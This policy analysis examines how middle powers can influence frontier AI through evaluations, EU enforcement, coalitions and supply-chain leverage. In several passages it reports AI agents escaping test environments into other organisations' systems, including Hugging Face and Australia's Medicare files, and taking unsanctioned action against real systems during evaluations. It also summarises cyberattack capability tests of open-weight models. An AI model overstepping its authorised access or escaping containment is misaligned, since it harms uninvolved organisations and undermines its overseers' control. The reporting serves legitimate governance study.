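AISI estimates the lag by looking for a closed model with similar results and counting the months between the two releases. It tested two Chinese models that were candidates for the most capable open-weight model at cyberattacks when they were released. The table shows the results for narrow tasks, such as finding a particular flaw, and for simulated attacks on whole networks.

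| Open-weight model | Kind of test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

The lag for open models released between January and September 2025 was 6 to 10 months, so the gap has narrowed. These numbers apply only to cyberattacks. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* cites a 2024 Epoch AI report that put the general lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, but that estimate is now old.

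On AISI's figures, a French model four months behind the frontier would have come out at most about three months before an equally capable Chinese one, and at about the same time for narrow tasks. That makes Leicht's clock less frightening, because Chinese developers have already started it. But the figures don't include an open model that matches Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, the closed models that made especially large jumps in April 2026, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. If Chinese developers take much longer to match these models, a French developer that stayed four months behind the frontier would make a far bigger difference.

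### The assessment of Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of Kimi K3. Moonshot had released the model as a service a week earlier and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser and gives credit for each stage of an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models, according to CAISI (2026).

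Kimi K3 didn't reach the most serious stage, running whatever code the attacker chooses, on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

The other test simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and the evaluators estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Starting with access to the network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times.

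The model succeeded in one of ten runs, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. This figure is only a rough illustration, because ten runs leave the true rate very uncertain and a real company might notice the first failed attempt and block the others. The test network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route deliberately included for the attacker to find. CAISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

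The evaluators turned off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so these scores overstate how useful the public versions are to criminals. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal might therefore prefer the open model, even though it is weaker. Price may also matter, since a long network-attack run cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

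TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence. Woodward and Rogoyski take the results as evidence that automated attacks on weakly defended companies no longer require one of a few closed models. They conclude that open-weight models are both more capable as a fallback and more politically risky than people commonly assume. A country that loses access to American models can rely on such a model instead, but the model's capability also gives Washington grounds to object.

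### What this means for middle-power developers

For now, the charge that a developer like Mistral endangers security is weak. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model on cyberattacks in June 2026, and another Chinese model, Kimi K3, then overtook it. Neither assessment gives the gap between Mistral and these models in months, but a new Mistral model that trailed them would give attackers little they couldn't already get.

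Critics could still accuse Mistral of carelessness. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations found that the company had published only a framework for moderating what users type, and no further tests of what its models could do. Publishing untested models is a bad habit even if one model is harmless, because the developer might not notice when a later one is harmful.

Beijing could make the charge more serious by holding back Chinese models. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding AI technologies to its list of controlled exports, and it ordered companies to register such exports while it considers the final rules, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft thresholds include 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters, or weights, and a top-ten world ranking on relevant leaderboards, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export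 controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its successors might need permission for export.

The Chinese commerce ministry says the controls are narrow and would not affect access through websites and APIs. It is less clear how they would treat the publication of model weights. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, a French or Korean model could become the strongest available to download, even if it hadn't improved. Its government could then face a serious charge of proliferation because of a decision made in Beijing.

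### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights reply that defenders need them too. With a downloaded model, defenders can keep their code private and study the model in ways that a closed service doesn't allow. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fight them off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

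That attack also shows that keeping weights secret doesn't guarantee safety. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards for a test and failed to isolate the models properly. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term danger comes from such failures in how companies run and contain models. But OpenAI could shut down its own agents, while a developer couldn't shut down a published model that a criminal was running on hidden machines.

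Zhou says that strengthening American open-weight models is part of the US government's response to China, so the government can hardly claim that publishing weights is always wrong. It could argue that a particular foreign model is too dangerous, but then it should be able to show what the model lets people do that they couldn't do before.

### Publishing only after tests

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, proposes that the safer a model proves in tests, the more openly its developer should release it. Developers would publish a model if the evidence showed they could keep its risks under control, and would restrict more dangerous ones. Government institutes would set the thresholds and describe the tests. A developer might have to present a safety case, a structured argument that links claims about a model's safety to evidence.

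Such a test could help judge blame by comparing a new model with the best open ones. Suppose a Korean developer finds that its model attacks the simulated network no better than Kimi K3. Publishing the model would add little to that danger, though the developer would still have to check for others, such as help with biological weapons. If the model instead succeeded nine times in ten, the developer could withhold the weights, give banks and software companies access first, and reconsider publication once they had fixed the flaws it found. Korean users could still use the model as a service in the meantime.

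The threshold would need a margin for error. AISI says its tests probably slightly underestimate what open models can do, because it didn't try everything that might improve their performance. Other people can also add tools or training after a model is published, when the developer can no longer withdraw it.

Voluntary rules can't stop one company from publishing what another holds back. OpenAI delayed an open-weight model in 2025 for safety reasons, but that decision didn't bind other developers. The British and American institutes had no power to stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3. If only cautious countries follow the rules, they lose users to less cautious competitors, and attackers still get a strong model from somewhere.

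A middle-power developer could promise to wait for a joint assessment like the one of Kimi K3 before releasing a model. If American evaluators had found that the model added little risk, Washington would struggle to call its release reckless. But the promise would give an American agency influence over when a French or Korean model came out. A country that built the model to escape American control might prefer to rely on the British institute or one of its own, but their approval would probably carry less weight in Washington.

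## What say middle powers have in how frontier AI is developed

South Korea could forbid a Korean developer to train a large model until the company had shown how it would keep the model under control. It has no such power over Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco. It can set conditions for selling or using Anthropic's models in Korea, but by then the company has already chosen the training data and run its own tests. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. Whether a model can produce them depends on its training data and safety tuning, which the developer controls, but people can make them wherever the model is available.

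A condition on sales can still influence development if the developer wants the market badly enough. But the final penalty, a ban, also hurts the country that imposes it. If Korea barred Claude, Korean companies would lose the model, just as they lost Fable 5 in June 2026. The threat of a ban is more credible from a market as large as the EU's, because the developer would lose more too.

Even a company that complies may change only its paperwork. After the EU tightened its data-protection law, companies rebuilt their data systems and then had little reason to keep a laxer version elsewhere. An AI company, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and write the extra risk assessments only for Europe. Schwab and colleagues also cite the opposing view, that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself. On this view, a separate European version would be expensive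 to make, so a company that follows the code in Europe would in effect follow it everywhere.

### The EU's powers since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand technical documents, evaluate models and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In serious cases it can restrict a model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with an annual turnover of €50 billion would risk up to €1.5 billion. A company can be fined just for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer.

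Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold Schwab and colleagues use for a frontier developer.

The detailed instructions are in the voluntary code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the Act but can choose another way of showing that it does. Signing doesn't give the other companies a legal presumption of compliance, because only a formal European standard can do that, and nobody has yet produced one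 for general-purpose models.

The AI Office may also lack the staff to check what companies say. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Office can call on a panel of 60 independent experts and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could be especially useful because the Office's staff are an ocean away from the laboratories.

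### How Brussels has used them

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. It required more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data to provide them and describe how they comply with EU copyright rules. Another set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The office also asked providers of the most advanced models about their additional duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

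In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their AI agents had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected European companies, and how the two developers had since changed their risk assessments. Their replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

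In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. After four months, the EU had used the law to get written answers from American developers, which no other middle power seems to have done, but it had not fined either company.

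A formal case would depend on whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Lawyers were already disputing the Act's scope in October, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example.

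If courts accept that reading, the EU will have some say over how a Californian company isolates its models during development, where middle powers otherwise have none. If they don't, a developer's carelessness in its own laboratory will mostly be a matter for American law.

American retaliation could stop the Commission before a court does. When the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price", according to Soares. A large fine on OpenAI could bring the same kind of tariff threat as a digital tax. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants the office to act early, argues that the first three to six months will set the tone for years.

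### Testing by public institutes

Britain has taken nearly the opposite route. Its AI Security Institute can't fine a developer or stop a release, but it has examined frontier models that most governments couldn't access. When a developer shares a model before release, the institute can report problems in time for them to be fixed. It can also show governments what a model does without relying on the developer's claims.

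The institute's tests have given a government without a frontier developer its own evidence about loss of control, as well as about hacking skill. In July 2026 the institute reported nineteen cases in ten evaluation runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people, according to Schwab and colleagues. The cases also show that testing a strong agent can itself be dangerous, which matters for other countries that want such an institute.

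Developers can ignore the institute's advice or stop sharing models, and the US government might tell them to stop. Almost none of the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues examined has the power to act on what it finds. Britain may gain a little more power. In October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would consider a law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

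British expertise and European legal powers would complement each other. A network of public institutes already links Britain and the EU with Kenya, Japan and others, including, nominally, the United States. But Chatham House noted in June that the network's members share technical information and have no mandate for political action. It proposed that the network also share warnings and support rapid-response teams in a crisis.

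### The rules in twenty jurisdictions

Few other middle powers have powers like the EU's. Schwab and colleagues looked for them in twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU separately from France and Germany. They chose the sample to cover nine regions and to suit the languages their team could read. To check the sample's range, they scored each jurisdiction on six equally weighted measures: its economy, defence, resources and compute, diplomacy, democratic and AI institutions, and part in international AI governance. The scores ran from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France. The sample isn't random, and the researchers warn against generalising from it.

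They read laws, official guidance, strategies and bills published up to 30 July 2026, and recorded every provision on general-purpose AI in four areas:

- assessing large-scale risks
- testing models or checking developers' claims
- banning certain uses or capabilities, and detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents

Where a full search found nothing, they recorded that too.

| What the study counted | Result |
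|---|---|
| Jurisdictions with provisions in at least three areas | 16 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with provisions in all four areas | 11 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with more than one provision in every area | 5 of 20 |
| Provisions that are binding law | 22% |
| Binding instruments that define general-purpose AI | 5 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions outside the EU with a binding duty on developers to have models evaluated | none |

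Most of these governments have written about frontier risks, but little of it requires developers to do anything. Japan and Kenya cover all four areas, but not with binding laws. Chile and Nigeria have only proposals. South Africa withdrew a draft AI policy in April and has nothing that met the study's test. South Korea comes closest to the EU, legally requiring AI companies across the economy to assess and manage risk.

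The risk assessments are often weak. Of the provisions on them, 46% put the duty on a public authority, and none of those requires the authority to look at a model before release. Fewer than a quarter of all risk-assessment provisions require anyone to send the result to a named authority. Governments also ban uses of AI nearly four times as often as they ban capabilities. A ban on using AI to make fake sexual images, for instance, applies only when somebody makes one, while a ban on models that can make them would have to apply before release.

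The counts are somewhat biased towards the EU, because the researchers built their categories partly from the AI Act. They also measure only what the texts require, not what happens in practice or how skilled officials are. Britain's institute therefore counts for little in the table, though it probably knows more about frontier models than many bodies with stronger legal powers.

### Summits and the United Nations

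Summits can't compel developers to do anything, but governments have used them to agree on wording and find partners. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 was the first global AI summit held in the global south, and its organisers especially emphasised sharing AI's benefits. Before the summit, ECFR hoped the EU would use it to start recruiting partners for a club of middle powers. Seven months after the summit, a group of middle-power leaders was still asking for common standards on testing and incident reports.

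Years of talks have produced one binding international treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions in the study negotiated or signed it. But Schwab and colleagues found that it gave none of them a duty aimed at general-purpose models, because it deals with AI systems in general. An earlier G7 agreement, the Hiroshima Process of 2023, singled out the most advanced systems but is not binding.

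Norway and Finland made the most ambitious recent attempt to influence how frontier AI is developed. On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, they published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment, with access for independent evaluators, and asks governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

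Leaders from twenty countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, signed the appeal, as did the president of the European Commission. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing at the launch. Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil were also missing. The appeal sets no thresholds and creates no testing regime.

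Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The agency's inspectors have the strongest rights in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which facilities to offer for inspection. An AI agency with the same rules could inspect Norway thoroughly, but Norway has no frontier models, and the countries that develop them could choose what to open to inspection.

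The UN already has an independent scientific panel on AI, which published its first thematic brief in September. Secretary-General António Guterres invited outside experts to contribute, including people from frontier laboratories and safety institutes, according to El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The panel can give a small country better information than it could gather itself, but companies hold much of the relevant knowledge and don't have to share it.

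Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil-rights group, objects that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and to hold developers liable. His comments appear in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

### Carney's coalitions

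In his Davos speech, Mark Carney said countries should form coalitions issue by issue, with partners who have enough in common to act together, a more modest proposal than a universal agreement. Hague (2026) quotes the passage approvingly. Such a coalition doesn't need the consent of a reluctant superpower, or even of every middle power. The September appeal fits this description fairly well. Norway has also promised to make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

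Carnegie Endowment's *The Middle Power Moment* (2026) expects such groups to keep changing from issue to issue, because middle powers have different interests and values. It also warns that both superpowers may try to thwart them. Middle powers that haven't built their own framework tend to join an American one. Brookings gives the example of Pax Silica, an American-led AI supply chain initiative that Japan and South Korea joined early and the EU joined in June 2026, after France had initially opposed it.

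Safety may be an especially hard subject for a coalition. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, finds that many middle powers worry far more about dependence than about catastrophes such as rogue agents, which seem remote to them. Even the Fable shutdown, which began with a safety concern, mainly increased their fear of American control. The September appeal tries to address both concerns by asking for stronger oversight that doesn't widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. The memo suggests that priorities could change if powerful models start causing serious harm across borders.

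### Who hears about an incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of this until September, so it couldn't investigate for about three months.

Australia could require developers to report such incidents, as the EU does. But a law about AI products sold in Australia might not cover an agent that reached the files from a developer's own systems abroad, and a company could argue that looking at a file wasn't serious enough to report. Schwab and colleagues find that reporting duties in their sample mostly come from older laws and fall on the businesses that use or supply AI, not on the developers. Hacking laws may apply, but police would first need to know about the incident. A testing institute might not have helped either, because it examines the models it receives and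 doesn't watch every agent a company runs.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and others signed the September appeal, which included a request for shared incident reports. A system for sharing these reports would help in a case like this one only if it bound the developer or the developer's home government, so it would need American cooperation.

The United States was arranging something similar with China. Chatham House noted that the two governments had agreed in May to reopen official talks on AI safety, paused since 2024. Senior officials from both countries met on 20 September, the day before the Norwegian-Finnish appeal, and pledged further talks, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. After Trump met Xi Jinping later that week, the US government announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents.

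Australia and other middle powers are not part of that dialogue. If the two superpowers agreed on safer testing, countries outside the talks would benefit too. But the superpowers could also settle an incident without telling a third country whose files were involved. Chatham House suggests that Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host informal contacts if the official talks stall. Hosting could help keep the two sides talking, but it would not give the host a say in what they agree.

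### Whether coordination is worth the effort

Leicht doubts that much of this effort can succeed. In March 2025 he published an essay called *The Early Death of International AI Governance*. Schwab and colleagues summarise the case he made in 2026 as follows. The EU has repeatedly delayed parts of the AI Act, and enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. International agreements can't bind an American government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. Rules with effects abroad worked best when few politicians were paying attention, which is no longer the case. He thinks that trying to restrain frontier development from outside was always of little use and is now counterproductive, and that middle powers should govern how their own people and companies use AI.

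So far, events support him only in part. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. But its powers over general-purpose models took effect on time, and American developers have answered its questions. The Commission hasn't yet imposed a penalty that would test his claim about political fragility.

His advice on deployment is sensible for most everyday risks, such as a hospital relying on a chatbot's bad diagnosis. It offers much less protection against an agent from outside. Australia can regulate AI in its own agencies carefully, but its rules won't stop a foreign developer's agent from opening those agencies' files.

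Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (March 2026) shares much of his pessimism. It argues that the political economy of AI makes international coordination nearly impossible for now, and that governments should prepare for a crisis that might make it possible. By October, Chatham House was somewhat more hopeful. Its article on British leadership describes the September appeal as a possible sign that middle powers are building the networks they need to coordinate, though it acknowledges that the appeal is only a call to action. The article argues that Britain should lead this work, even though Britain is not among the signatories. Prime minister Andy Burnham has promised British leadership on a global AI agreement, and Britain will chair the G20 in 2027.

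The G20 is a better place than most to seek an agreement because it includes both superpowers, though either could easily block one there. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead but needs the United States and China on board. He and Leicht largely agree on that point. They differ more on whether preparing for an agreement is a good use of time when the two superpowers may never sign.

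Schwab and colleagues make the best case for preparing anyway. They accept that a middle power acting alone can't constrain frontier laboratories by treaty, but argue that it can fill gaps in its own rules without waiting for the world to agree on which capabilities to ban. An office that receives incident reports and has engineers who understand them would be useful to Australia even if the UN never created an agency. It would also do little damage to American goodwill, unlike a billion-euro fine.

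The Commission's decision on OpenAI and Anthropic will be a harder test. If the Commission opens a case and the companies change how they isolate their agents in every market, a market without a frontier developer will have influenced how others build frontier AI. If the Commission drops the matter under threat of tariffs, Leicht's argument will be much stronger.

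## What middle powers can bargain with

Regulation gives middle powers little influence over American developers, but those developers need things that other countries make. Making advanced AI chips requires Dutch lithography machines, and the memory packaged with the chips comes from three suppliers, two of them South Korean. American AI companies also want land, electricity, industrial data and customers abroad. Governments could use any of these to bargain for access to frontier models, though most provide less leverage than they seem to.

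### Who holds what

After the June 2026 directive, Judith Dada listed in The Economist what each country could bring to a bargaining coalition. guywj summarises her list in *The Future's Not Set* and adds that each position is fragile alone, but together they might be enough to win access to American models. The table combines her list with lists by Leicht. The last column is a rough estimate.

| Asset | Main holders | How soon the US would feel its loss |
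|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips | Netherlands | Years |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Months |
| Other chipmaking equipment and materials | Japan | Months for materials, years for equipment |
| Power and sites for data centres | Norway, Canada, Australia, Gulf states | Hours for a running data centre, years for a planned one |
| Industrial data and factories | Germany, Japan, South Korea, Italy, India | Years |
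| Customers | EU, Japan, India | Months, as contracts end |

The Dutch position looks the strongest. ASML is the only company that makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, and its revenue was €32.7 billion in 2025, according to Singh's online guide *Synaptic*. But its machines mostly go to chip factories in Asia. To deprive Nvidia of chips, the Netherlands would have to stop deliveries to TSMC in Taiwan, which would hurt another middle power first. The most advanced machines also contain American parts, including a light source made in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate by stopping ASML's production.

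High-bandwidth memory sits next to an AI processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. Only the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix and the American company Micron make it. Barczentewicz reports in *Build, don't block* that customers now pay in advance on long-term contracts to secure their share. The shortage gives South Korea more bargaining power, since no buyer could quickly replace two of the three suppliers. But the Korean companies would have to break those contracts to carry out a threat to withhold supply, and Micron could then charge more for any memory it had not already sold.

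Factories matter for a different reason. Leicht thinks AI multiplies industrial output, so its value depends on how much industry there is to multiply. Suppose China has 180 units of industrial capacity and AI doubles its output to 360. With 100 units, the United States would need AI that multiplies output 3.6 times to keep up, but if allies added another 80, doubling would be enough. An American government in a close race with China would then have reason to share its models with German and Japanese manufacturers. The argument fails if AI lets the United States build new factories quickly, which Leicht considers possible but wouldn't count on.

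Market size is the most familiar bargaining tool, but it may be becoming less effective. Leicht noted in January 2025 that access to the European market had long been reason enough for technology companies to accept costly rules, but that this had started to change. Using more AI makes a country a more valuable customer but also more dependent, so a cut-off would hurt both the country and its foreign suppliers more.

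### When a threat works

A threat to withhold something works if the other government expects to lose more from the withholding than it gains by restricting access. That government must also believe the threat, and it won't if the threatening country couldn't bear the retaliation.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States gains €10 billion a year by keeping a new model for American firms. The Netherlands threatens to stop supplying lithography machines, which would cost the United States €30 billion a year. If American officials think there is an even chance that the Dutch will follow through, they expect to lose €15 billion a year and should share the model. If they think the chance is one in five, the expected loss is €6 billion a year, and they should keep the model for American firms.

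There is good reason to doubt that the Dutch would carry out a threat of embargo. Suppose an embargo would cost the Netherlands €8 billion a year in lost sales and €12 billion through American retaliation, while going without a frontier model costs it €5 billion. Even if Washington were certain to restore access, the Dutch would be paying €20 billion to recover €5 billion.

The calculation changes when countries act together. If seven countries lose €40 billion a year between them without the model, and an embargo would cost them €30 billion, the embargo is worth attempting when its chance of success is above 75%. But the United States can aim its retaliation at one member, such as the Netherlands. Unless the other six compensate the Netherlands, it still does better by leaving the coalition.

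An embargo is weaker still because it takes time to hurt. A bank that loses a model notices within hours, but chip factories keep running on the machines they already have, so an embargo on new ones mainly slows later expansion. Suppose the American loss of €30 billion a year starts only after the first year. By then the coalition has lost €40 billion from going without the model, while the United States has gained €10 billion and lost nothing. Even if the embargo were certain to last, the United States would not be worse off until 18 months had passed. With an even chance that it lasts, that point comes after three years. An American government that expects the coalition to fall apart within a year can therefore wait.

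Some versions of the threat would hurt sooner, such as ASML no longer servicing machines it has already sold or Korean companies holding back memory. ECFR's *Back to the future* proposes a different bargain, in which Europe keeps restricting exports of lithography machines to China and the United States guarantees Europe a supply of AI chips. If Washington refused, Europe would loosen the restrictions, and ASML would gain Chinese customers instead of losing sales. The United States would probably retaliate more harshly, though, because the machines would be helping its main rival.

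### Data centres in exchange for access

A country can bargain without threats through a compute-for-access deal, in which it hosts data centres for a frontier developer and the developer guarantees it access to its models in return. Leicht, who favours this approach, told 80,000 Hours that hosts should ask for access parity, which means that their users get the same models at the same time as users in the developer's home market. If Anthropic had such deals and put a model on sale in the United States, it would also have to sell it in each country hosting its data centres under them.

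The host country offers land, a grid connection and quick permits, perhaps with narrow exemptions from planning rules. Leicht thinks there is a realistic chance that large cloud companies would pay for the construction. Developers are short of inference capacity, and building abroad also protects them against local opposition to data centres in the United States and the risks of having all their computing in one country.

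The offer is attractive only if the country can build quickly, since a developer has little reason to go abroad if construction takes four years. Leicht's benchmark for a large data centre is 18 to 24 months, and he thinks a country able to provide about a gigawatt in one to two years could probably get access parity in return. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a data centre using that much all year would consume about 8.8 terawatt-hours of electricity.

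The offer is also worth less if chips are scarcer than sites. Barczentewicz cites a SemiAnalysis report that customers had already booked all the rental capacity due to come online through August and September 2026. If a developer can't get enough chips, a site in Norway only gives it another place to put chips that would otherwise have gone to Texas. Hosts have a stronger case when American power lines and permits are the main obstacle, because a developer with chips waiting for power can use a foreign site to serve more customers at once.

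Leicht prefers contracts with developers to a guarantee from Washington, which can reopen an agreement over an unrelated dispute, such as one about food standards. A developer that has promised access parity has a reason to take the host country's side. If the US government planned to keep a model from foreign markets, Anthropic and Nvidia could cite their contracts and the gigawatts of capacity they had abroad, and ask for an exemption for the countries involved. Officials may find that request easier to grant than one from a foreign embassy.

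The lobbying might still fail. An export order would override the contract, and a developer would obey its own government. The host could reserve the right to give the data centre's capacity to a competitor if access stopped, so that the developer would lose more by breaching the contract. That loss would depend on how much of its inference the developer ran there. A developer with a tenth of its inference in Norway would lose a tenth of its service, while one with a hundredth there might barely notice. The Future Society suggests that some kinds of leverage may appear only above a certain scale. It adds that developers, or the governments that license them, may refuse to place model weights in Europe if security there is too weak.

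Access parity also doesn't remove every supply risk. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht distinguishes three risks for a country that imports AI: its supplier can raise prices, reduce the supply or cut it off. Equal access to a model doesn't guarantee enough computing power to run it. During a shortage, a developer could keep selling the model in Denmark but answer Danish requests slowly and blame technical limits. Countries can't stockpile inference as they stockpile oil. A good contract would therefore specify how much computing capacity the country gets as well as a release date, and the country would buy from several suppliers. For its most sensitive uses, it would need secure data centres at home and a weaker model from a close ally in reserve.

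### What countries have obtained so far

Leicht said in mid-2026 that no existing deal guaranteed access parity. The table compares three national deals, as he described them, with Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, as it stood in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | What the partner offers | Result | Guaranteed access to frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Sites for data centres | Permission to import advanced chips | None |
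| Norway | A site for a data centre | OpenAI partly withdrew, and Microsoft took over | None, though the talks had pointed that way |
| Britain | Data-centre sites, as part of a wider technology deal | Stalled | None |
| Pax Silica | Cooperation on supply chains and technology controls | Declarations, working groups and a few projects | A promise to try |

The Emirates had little bargaining power because Washington was reluctant to allow the chips to be exported at all. Norway negotiated before governments were seriously worried about losing access to models. Britain's experience is the most discouraging, because the American government that signed the agreement had strong reasons to want it to succeed. In December 2025 the United States brought food safety standards into the talks. OpenAI then withdrew from its part of the project, citing copyright rules and energy prices. The food dispute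 supports Leicht's preference for dealing with companies, but OpenAI's withdrawal shows that companies can back out too.

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. By August 2026 it included 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. In the founding *Pax Silica Declaration*, members say they will "endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to the full range of AI technology. This doesn't commit any member to supplying a particular model, and Bean notes that critics call the initiative non-binding and unfocused. He still considers it the best available group for American technology policy, but warns that it will lose support if partners don't see clear benefits.

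On 15 November 2026 the United States signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed that protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure is a shared task, and proposed five working groups, on subjects including AI adoption and security. The full text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), mentions "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" in its preamble but creates no right to it. The Netherlands, which holds the strongest chokepoint, did not sign, although The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed it among Pax Silica's members in June.

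Signing the pact did little to protect countries from US trade measures either. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department released its new chip rule on the day of the signing. The rule singled out five countries for extra licences, including Singapore, so the US treated Singapore as both a trusted partner and a suspected transit route. Ten days later Washington proposed tariffs on Japan and South Korea, which had both signed.

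The money is modest so far. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a proposed fund of $250 million and a $50 million cargo-verification project in Panama. The fund would be less than a thousandth of what private investors put into American AI in 2025.

Washington wants to sell to members, which gives them one source of leverage. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, said at the Hudson Institute that the United States must make American-led systems "the global default". Members can reasonably ask for a written supply guarantee, and the working group on AI adoption would be an obvious place to request one.

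### The charge of vassalage

Leicht has also proposed that European manufacturers combine their factories and data with American models, so that each side needs the other. The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, rejects this completely. She objects even to calling Europe a middle power, because she thinks the label makes it a supplicant. She mainly asks who would control the combined system once a factory depended on someone else's model, and who would keep the profit.

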